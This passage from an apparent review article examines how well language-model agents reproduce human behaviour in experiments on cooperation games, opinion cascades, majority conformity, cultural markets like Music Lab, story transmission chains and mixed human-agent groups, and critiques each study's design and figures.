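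The researchers then switched to the payoffs of the stag hunt, a game in which mutual cooperation pays 6 points and defecting against a cooperator pays only 4. The first three models still cooperated with their copies almost every time. DeepSeek-R1's scores mostly stayed close to the 32 points that constant mutual defection would earn. (The paper labels these scores as results for the old payoffs with new action names, but both players can reach the reported 96 points only with the new payoffs.)

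Georgousis and colleagues treat continued defection as a sign that a model is relying on the familiar game, but it could also be caution. If the partner cooperates with probability *q*, cooperating earns 1 + 5*q* points on average and defecting earns 2 + 2*q*, so a player who thinks *q* is below one third should defect. Continued cooperation is also ambiguous, because a model that always cooperates with its copy does well in both games without noticing the change. The models did respond to their opponents, though, and soon defected against a program that always defected.

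Renaming the actions "stag" and "hare" without changing the payoffs had little effect on the stronger models, but it made weaker ones, especially Mistral Large, slower to adapt and less consistent.

### How newer models treat the last round

The SILICA and Qwen2.5 models are small. Affonso's tests include much stronger models, which ended their games in very different ways. Their prompts all specified ten rounds.

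Claude Opus 4.6 almost always cooperated in the first round and cooperated 56.9% of the time in the last. Gemini 3 Pro started at 86.9% and stayed above 54% through round nine, then never cooperated in round ten. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 2.7% of the time in every round. All three final rates fall outside the human range of 10% to 20%.

Affonso suggests that Claude treats cooperation as a value in itself, while Gemini builds trust and then exploits it. Claude's cooperation may have declined for a simpler reason, which is that it was retaliating. The strongest models played against fixed strategies, some of which defect, and Claude cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated but 4.5% of the time after a defection. Retaliation can't explain why Gemini's cooperation dropped to zero in a single round. Gemini may have worked out that the last round has no consequences,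 or it may have learned the textbook rule to defect. SILICA's changed game could separate these explanations, because only a model following the rule would still defect.

Cooperation also changed sharply from one version to the next. Among OpenAI's smaller models, it fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% in Gemini 3. An average cooperation rate close to that of humans in one version is therefore little evidence about the next. The overall ranking is less reliable than it may appear from these figures, because many of the smaller models played one another as well as fixed strategies.

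### Betrayal and changing partners

Earlier studies found large differences in how models respond to a partner's behaviour. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) paired GPT-4 with a partner that defected once and then always cooperated, and GPT-4 defected for the rest of the game. By contrast, *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2025) found that some models cooperated more than people do.

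An unforgiving response may still be humanlike. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) cites evidence that trust is difficult to restore after a betrayal in both people and models. More strangely, Llama-3.3-70B in Affonso's data cooperated more often after its opponent had defected (22.2% of the time) than after its opponent had cooperated (14.3%).

People also cooperate much less with strangers than with a lasting partner. In a 100-round experiment, they cooperated 56.1% of the time when they kept the same partner and 28.5% when partners changed. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) tested five small models under similar conditions, with the choices labelled by colours instead of "cooperate" and "defect".

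None of the five models reproduced the human drop in cooperation when partners change. Qwen2.5-7B cooperated in every round of both versions, and Gemma's rate fell only from 93% to 88%. Llama-3.1-8B and a small Phi model cooperated more when partners changed. Phi's rate rose to 50% from 28% with a lasting partner, which happens to equal the human average with strangers. Each model played only one 100-round game per version. The version with changing partners also used an opponent without a memory, so the two versions differed in more than what the models were told about their partners.

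### A better match in one-shot games

The most favourable evidence comes from games that people play only once. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) used language models to repeat an experiment first run with more than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona. The experiment covered 121 two-player games. Mutual cooperation always earned each player 10 points and mutual defection 5, while the payoff for defecting against a cooperator varied from 5 to 15 and the payoff for cooperating with a defector from 0 to 10.

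Only 25 of these games are prisoner's dilemmas. The others include harmony games, in which cooperating always earns more, and stag hunts. Each model played every game 20 times. The table compares the models' cooperation rates with people's. The typical error is the square root of the average squared difference between the two rates across the games.

| | Average cooperation | Correlation with people | Typical error |
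|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48% | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 0.89 | 18 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57% | 0.79 | 25 points |
| Mistral-7B | 72% | 0.70 | 30 points |
| Equilibrium for selfish players | 50% | 0.78 | 31 points |

Even without personas, Llama predicted people's cooperation clearly better than the standard theory did. The theory still reached a correlation of 0.78, which shows that part of the pattern is easy to predict, since almost any sensible player cooperates more when the reward for cooperating is higher.

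Cera Palatsi and colleagues then had Llama play 320 new games, extending the range of the two varying payoffs to 0–20. The model mostly cooperated when cooperating with a defector paid at least as much as defecting against a cooperator. The researchers preregistered a human experiment to test whether Llama or the equilibrium better predicts people's choices in these games. Nobody had run it when the study appeared, whereas Manning and Horton had thousands of people play their new versions of the 11–20 game.

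As the researchers argue, Llama cannot have memorised games that nobody has played, but all the evidence that it resembles people comes from the 121 published games. They also point out that models trained on similar text behave differently, which would be surprising if they all retrieved the same results. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of prisoner's dilemma tournaments, makes the same argument and adds that models adapted to opponents they could not have met before. Both arguments are evidence against models recalling particular results or moves, but the models could still have learned a rule, such as copying the opponent's last move. Such a rule would also work against new opponents, and some models may follow it more closely than others.

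### Why the same models can look so different

The choice of model does not explain this disagreement, though it explains many others between studies. SILICA also tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In its repeated prisoner's dilemma, Llama cooperated in 94% of rounds and Qwen in all of them. In the one-shot games, Llama cooperated less than people on average, and Qwen stayed close to the selfish equilibrium, which in a prisoner's dilemma means defecting.

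One likely reason is repetition. In early trials of the one-shot games, the models tended to cooperate to influence future rounds, so Cera Palatsi and colleagues added a statement that there would be only one round. A one-shot game also has no trajectory across rounds, so the failure that SILICA found most often can't occur in it.

The two studies also collected answers differently. When Llama had to reply with a single letter, its choices in the one-shot games looked almost random. Its choices matched the human pattern only after the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning and had a second model discard replies with faulty arithmetic or logic. They also revised the instructions repeatedly to correct misunderstandings. A researcher who asks Llama for a choice without this procedure therefore shouldn't expect the same match.

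The studies also measure fit differently. Llama's behavior correlates strongly with people's, but its typical error is 18 points, more than the 10 points that SILICA allows for public goods contributions.

Groups whose members behave differently can also have the same average cooperation rate. The original researchers sorted the festival visitors into types. About 17% always cooperated and 12% chose more or less at random, while the other types followed rules that lead to defection in a prisoner's dilemma. If the random choosers cooperate half the time, the overall cooperation rate would be 17% plus 6%, or 23%. A group of identical agents that each cooperate with a probability of 23% would have the same average.

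### Similar groups, different individuals

Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, examined both group and individual behaviour. They repeated a large experiment in which people played the prisoner's dilemma with all their neighbours in a network. One network was a grid of 625 players with four neighbours each, and the other had 604 players with between two and 16 neighbours each. In a control version, the neighbours changed every round.

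The researchers first compared nine open-weight models on the grid and kept the one that behaved most like people, a version of Meta's Llama 4. As with people, cooperation among its agents fell in the early rounds and then levelled off, and it reached similar levels on both networks. Most SILICA models failed to produce this group-level decline, but the researchers had chosen this model because it fit human behavior best.

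The individual results were less similar. The table gives the average cooperation rate and its standard deviation across individuals, in percentage points.

| Network | Average, people | Average, agents | Spread, people | Spread, agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed neighbours | 36.8% | 29.1% | 17.0 | 6.9 |
| Uneven network, fixed neighbours | 40.5% | 31.4% | 15.8 | 14.8 |
| Grid, changing neighbours | 29.2% | 23.8% | 20.9 | 4.7 |
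| Uneven network, changing neighbours | 32.2% | 36.1% | 20.9 | 8.9 |

The agents varied almost as much as people only on the uneven network with fixed neighbours, perhaps because their positions in it differed so much. Even there, their individual cooperation rates were not distributed much like people's. An imaginary population in which everyone cooperated with the same fixed probability came closer to the human distribution, though the comparison somewhat favours the imaginary population because its probability was set to the human average. Giving the agents different sampling temperatures didn't make them more varied.

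The agents' decision rules also differed from people's. People were more likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours had just cooperated, though this tendency depended on whether they had just cooperated themselves. On the grid with fixed neighbours, agents that had just defected became less likely to cooperate as more neighbours cooperated, the opposite of the human pattern. For agents that had just cooperated, the probability of cooperating again differed from the human figure by 39 percentage points on average. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues found that replacing a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random reduced some of these errors, but the mismatch in decision rules remained.

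Agents can roughly reproduce the human group result while following individual rules different from people's, because many rules lead to the same average. Suppose people cooperate 60% of the time after cooperating and 20% after defecting. The share who cooperate, *x*, then settles where *x* = 0.6*x* + 0.2(1 − *x*), which is one third. Agents that cooperate 20% of the time after cooperating and 40% after defecting also settle at one third, the solution to *x* = 0.2*x* + 0.4(1 − *x*).

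The two populations look the same, with a third of each usually cooperating, until something disturbs them. Suppose a campaign persuades everyone to cooperate for one round. In the next round, 60% of the people cooperate, but only 20% of the agents do. A researcher who relied on the agents would wrongly predict that cooperation drops below its usual level as soon as the campaign ends.

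## How opinions, behaviours and stories spread through groups

People also influence one another when they have nothing to gain by cooperating. They copy a stranger's guess, take up a neighbour's habit, download a popular song or retell a story. Social scientists study each with a different kind of experiment.

In an information cascade, people ignore their own evidence because earlier choices outweigh it. In Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt's 1997 experiment, participants guessed in turn which of two urns was in use. One urn held two light balls and one dark ball, and the other held two dark balls and one light ball. Each person privately drew one ball and heard all the earlier guesses. If the first two people guess the same urn, their draws favour it by four to one. A third person whose ball suggests the other urn should still follow them, because the three draws together favour their guess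 by two to one. Everyone after that is in the same position, so, as *Steering the Herd* (2025) explains, the group stops learning from private information. In the 1997 experiment, cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which early guesses made one possible.

In social contagion, a behaviour spreads between neighbours in a network. Damon Centola reported in 2010 that about 54% of people in clustered networks, where a person's neighbours are also linked to one another, joined an online health forum, compared with 38% in random networks. People were more likely to join after several neighbours had joined, which happens more often in clustered networks.

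Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts built a cultural market called Music Lab in 2006. Participants chose among 48 unfamiliar songs, and some could see how often others had downloaded each one. Visible counts made the songs' success more unequal and harder to predict.

In a transmission chain, each person retells the story the previous person told. According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, negative details survive better than positive ones, and social details better than non-social ones.

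### Following a visible majority

The simplest agent version shows each agent all the others' opinions. *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2025) gave each agent one of two opinions with meaningless names, *k* and *z*. The program picked one agent at a time, listed the current opinions of all its "friends" and asked which opinion it wanted to support. Agents had no memory and did not see their own previous opinion. The study used ten models from 2023 and 2024.

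Let *m* be the lead of *k* over *z* as a share of the group. If 70 of 100 agents support *k* and 30 support *z*, *m* is 0.4. The probability that an agent chooses *k* is roughly

*P*(*m*) = ½[1 + tanh(*βm*)],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. De Marzo and colleagues call *β* the majority force. In the example, an agent chooses *k* 50% of the time if *β* is 0, 69% if it is 1 and 92% if it is 3. An agent that copied one randomly chosen member would choose *k* 70% of the time, which leaves the split about where it was. Only a force above 1 reliably turns a small lead into a large one.

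Complete agreement takes a stronger force, because a single dissenter breaks it. With a *β* of 3, an agent facing a unanimous group dissents about 0.25% of the time. If each agent answers once, this produces on average about 0.12 dissenters in a group of 50 and 2.5 in a group of 1,000. The group can agree completely if this number stays below one, which requires *β* to exceed about half the natural logarithm of the group size, or 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

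For most models, *β* also fell as the group grew. The critical group size is the size at which *β* drops below the threshold. De Marzo and colleagues put it at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's *β* was still above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested.

The weaker models failed to reach agreement even though they could usually identify the majority. Groups of 50 GPT-3.5 Turbo agents never agreed, yet the same model found the more frequent letter in a list of 51 about 95% of the time.

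The formula is a copying rule, which physicists also use for magnets, whose atoms tend to align with one another. The experiment therefore measures how strongly a model copies a visible majority, and provides no evidence that the agents deliberate. The wording of the prompt also affects the results. For Llama 3 70B, two of five prompt versions produced a curve that the formula doesn't describe well.

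The comparison with people is weak because nobody gave people the same task. AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, a press release about the version published in *Science Advances* in 2026, contrasts the 1,000 agents with Dunbar's number, the 150 to 200 people with whom a person can socialise without rigid rules. A thousand people might also agree on a letter if they could see a complete list of opinions.

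### When one opinion is more attractive

The names *k* and *z* matter because models strongly prefer "yes" to "no". De Marzo and colleagues swapped the names at random to cancel small preferences, but swapping could not cancel one this strong.

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) measured such preferences instead of removing them. They gave nine models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemma 3 27B, 100 pairs of opinions, mostly political. They replaced *m* in the formula with *m* + *h*, where *h* is the model's bias. A bias of 0.2 works like a 20-point lead for the preferred opinion, so an agent facing a 60–40 majority against that opinion would be undecided.

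Groups of Gemma agents choosing between "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels" settled on renewable energy whether they started evenly split or with a large majority for fossil fuels. The model's preference explains this outcome, whatever the agents say to one another. Evenly split groups also settled on "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification", but groups that started with 90% support for biological sex classification almost always stayed with it.

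The formula predicts which of these happens. With a *β* of 2, for example, a group can remain on the less preferred side only if the bias is below about 0.27. More than 60% of the pairs met the corresponding condition for Gemma, and about 30% did for OpenAI's model. Consensus in a simulated society may therefore reflect the model's own opinion, the society's starting majority or both, and a researcher has to vary the starting point to find out which.

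An early simulation had the same problem with facts. In 2024, Yun-Shiuan Chuang and colleagues had agents with different personas exchange messages about questions such as climate change. The agents drifted towards the scientifically accurate answer, and their opinions stayed divided only when the prompt gave them a confirmation bias. People who reject a scientific consensus don't usually drift this way, so the agents were poor stand-ins for them. Adding the bias to the prompt restores the division, but it also means the researchers have supplied the cause themselves.

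Other studies describe a threshold instead of a gradual pull. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert reported in 2025 that agents keep their opinion when peers disagree slightly and change it abruptly once disagreement passes a certain level. The smallest models that Soffer and colleagues tested showed a similarly abrupt change, with conformity falling from 25% when two of seven peers were correct to 3.5% when four were. A steep majority force produces the same shape, so a threshold is not evidence of a more complicated process than copying. With a *β* of 10, the chance of choosing an opinion rises from 12% to 88% as its support grows from 45% to 55%.

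### Cascades without a live sequence

*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) adapts the urn experiment to diagnoses, court cases and investments. Nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, received one private clue and the decisions of one to three advisors. The prompt stated that each was 67% reliable in the medical task, 55% in the legal task and 70% in the investment task.

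When the evidence favoured one option, the models chose it in 85% to 100% of trials. Every clue was equally reliable, so counting the clues on each side gives the same choices as probability theory. When private and public evidence cancelled out, the models followed their own clue 54% of the time in the medical task and 61% in the investment task, but only 40% in the legal task.

The paper treats the legal result as a sign of something like normative conformity. It estimates that, in the legal case, the models gave each advisor's opinion 1.55 times the weight it should have had, and their own clue 0.81 times. But a clue that is 55% reliable should have so little weight that multiplying it by 1.55 raises the probability only from 55% to about 58%. Confidence ratings that were slightly too high could therefore explain much of the effect.

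The agents received the same kinds of information as Anderson and Holt's participants, but no cascade could form because the advisors' decisions were scripted and no later agent had to rely on an earlier agent's choice. In a real cascade, later guesses repeat earlier ones and add no evidence. The agents did not have to account for this, because the prompt described each advisor's accuracy as if the advisors had decided independently. The study therefore tests how a model combines evidence and does not closely replicate the urn experiment.

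Running agents in a live sequence adds another difficulty, because later agents depend on the choices of earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues included an experiment in which four consumers decide in turn whether to buy a product. Some know its value, and the rest have to infer it from the waiting time that earlier purchases create. Some models chose poorly even when they knew the value, so later consumers could learn little from the waiting time. The experiment can therefore fail even if the uninformed agents would have read a clear signal correctly.

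How agents learn each other's opinions can affect how much they herd. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) revisits a herding experiment in which the prompt stated how many agents had chosen each answer. When agents had to work out the others' opinions from a round-table discussion instead, herding shrank and in some set-ups disappeared. The paper argues that leading models recognise the original experiment from the count. But a count also makes the majority answer easier to identify and copy, so the change doesn't prove that recognition caused the herding.

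### Music Lab with 168,480 agents

The closest replication in this family is *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), which rebuilt Music Lab with 13 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The study used 48 newly generated songs so that none would be in the models' training data. Each agent had a persona with favourite genres, chose four titles, read the lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend.

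For each model, 1,440 agents chose songs without any information about the other agents, so their choices measured each song's own appeal. Another 16 groups of 720 agents, called worlds, started with no recommendations and developed separately. In eight worlds, agents saw how many recommendations each song had, with the titles in random order. In the other eight, they saw the same counts with the most recommended songs listed first.

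As with people, the worlds diverged when counts were visible. Hashemi and colleagues measure unpredictability as the average difference in a song's share of recommendations between two worlds, so a song with 10% in one world and 2% in another differs by 8 points. Models without extended reasoning were more than twice as unpredictable as people. Reasoning models were only slightly more unpredictable than people on average, and GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell just below the human level when popular songs came first. Models with higher scores on a general intelligence index tended to be less susceptible to social influence.

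The agents reproduced the direction of the main effect but not the way choices changed over time, where they differed more clearly from humans. In 15 of the 16 human worlds, later choices matched the songs' own appeal better than earlier ones did, so good songs recovered from a bad start. With unordered counts, the human correlation between popularity and appeal rose from 0.63 in the first half to 0.77 in the second. In the agents' worlds, the match improved in some and worsened in others, and with ordered lists the average change was close to zero.

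Copying explains much of this, but not all. If agents recommended songs purely in proportion to their current counts, early luck would be enough to make some songs popular and to make worlds differ. When the list was ordered, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted later popularity better than a song's own appeal did in all 13 models. But popularity remained positively correlated with appeal in every model, which pure copying wouldn't explain. Copying mixed with some taste would fit both results.

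Knowledge of Music Lab probably doesn't explain the size of the effect. A model might have learned that popular songs become more popular, but most models exceeded the published human result instead of reproducing it. The agents also had no correct answer to converge on.

The agents did not have quite the same information or task as people, however. They read lyrics instead of listening to the songs, had to pick exactly four, and recommended songs instead of downloading them. When they could pick twelve, the worlds diverged less. Hashemi and colleagues therefore treat the human figures as a rough benchmark and call for a matched experiment with people.

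### Contagion through neighbours

None of these experiments closely replicates Centola's. The agents in the music market see totals for their whole world, so they have no neighbours. Naming games on networks limit whom an agent meets, but the agents choose between words rather than whether to take up a behaviour. Hashemi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Han and others in which seven agents discussed misinformation. The agents agreed faster in denser networks, but with a greater risk of a confident wrong answer.

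Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Opinion dynamics* that contagion can be modelled as a choice between two opinions, although such models often assume that nobody switches back. A faithful version with agents would compare clustered and random networks in which everyone has the same number of neighbours, show each agent only its own neighbours' choices, and include a control group with no neighbours. Agents can agree without the effort that joining a forum takes people, and language models' tendency to answer "yes" could spread the behaviour without any social influence.

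### Retelling a story

In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) used stories from five human studies. They asked the January 2023 version of ChatGPT to shorten a story, then repeated the request on its output, for three steps in total. They ran five such chains per study.

In all five studies, ChatGPT favoured the same kinds of content as people. For example, it kept more of the details that were negative, social, threatening or in line with gender stereotypes. In one story a man "takes" an old woman's bag, and most later versions made him a thief. But people's early retellings had favoured details that contradicted stereotypes, while ChatGPT favoured details that fitted them from the first retelling. ChatGPT also kept gossip better than other social information, which people had not done.

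ChatGPT was given the same texts as people in the human studies, but a different task. People retell a story from memory, while ChatGPT had it in the prompt and was told to leave things out. The result is therefore evidence about which content a model keeps when it shortens a text, but provides little evidence about forgetting. Most of the change came in the first step, so a single summary would have shown nearly the same bias. Acerbi and Stubbersfield attribute the bias to the training text, in which people have already passed on the content they prefer. The training text may also have included the original studies.

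Results from much longer chains are less like those from humans. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran 100 separate chains, in each of which Gemini 3.0 Flash passed on "the important parts" of a text 100 times. About nine of the 26 details in a 195-word news article survived, mostly in a text of about 50 words. The name of the city always remained, but quotations and expressions of doubt usually disappeared within a few steps.

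Ghafouri and Ferrara also wrote ten versions of a text on artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absolutely certain. On a scale from 0 to 10, the versions' certainty started between 2.4 and 7.2 and always ended near 4.4. Human retellings tend to become more certain, but these chains moved towards the middle from both sides. This looks like a pull towards the model's usual style. Unlike a human chain, which passes through people with different habits, a chain in which one model repeatedly follows the same instruction should settle on text that the model leaves almost unchanged.

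The chains also reduced emotion, especially morally charged negative emotion, which seems to conflict with ChatGPT's preference for negative events. Both findings can be true, because a model may keep the theft in a story but describe it in less emotional language. The difference may also arise because the two studies used models released years apart.

### People and agents in the same group

When people take part alongside agents, researchers can measure the agents' influence on them directly, whether or not the agents resemble people. The simplest test is to have people read texts that agents have passed along a chain. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's study, readers found texts from the end of a chain more credible and polished than the originals, but remembered fewer facts from them.

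*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied how people and agents influence each other. In each of 40 rounds, a program paired participants at random without telling them whether their partner was a person or an agent. Both partners described the same abstract shape, then saw each other's description and a similarity score. The agents ran on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open-weight model from 2025. The table shows how similar in meaning the final descriptions were on average.

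| Share of agents | Similarity of final descriptions |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 |
| 12.5% | 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.59 |
| 75% | 0.73 |

A few agents seemed to help the group agree, while a larger share disrupted agreement. When agents were a large majority, the group agreed again, but on a different kind of description. When agents made up 12.5% of the group, the final descriptions used words such as "rabbit" and "sit". At 75%, the descriptions listed triangles and squares, and comparisons with animals or objects fell from 80% of expressions to 5%. When agents made up a third or more of the group, people adapted their language to the agents more than the agents adapted to them.

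A simple rule accounts for that direction. If a person moves 20% of the way towards the partner's description at each meeting and an agent moves 10%, the two will converge two thirds of the way from the person's starting point to the agent's. Chen and colleagues found that people adopted more of their partners' expressions in the first half of the game. The agents also started out more alike than people, so they influenced people in the same direction.

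The rule doesn't explain why agreement was lowest at one third, and that finding needs to be replicated. The 12.5% condition had only three agents, which implies 24 participants in all. With so few participants, differences between conditions may partly reflect differences between the particular groups tested.

Changing the agents while keeping their share of the group at one third gives better causal evidence. When Chen and colleagues prompted the agents to keep their own expressions, agreement fell by a further 10%, but the agents had more influence on the ideas in the final descriptions. When the researchers substituted a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model, similarity rose from 0.53 to 0.73 and the agents had less influence on those ideas. The effect of adding agents to a human group therefore depends on the model and its instructions as well as the number of agents.

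Mixing people and agents can also preserve variety. Hashemi and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Shiiku and others in which networks of people, agents or both revised stories. The stories became more alike in the agent-only networks, while mixed networks balanced creativity and diversity better. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) has one person plan, write, review or revise a story while agents do the rest, a design that could help explain this difference.
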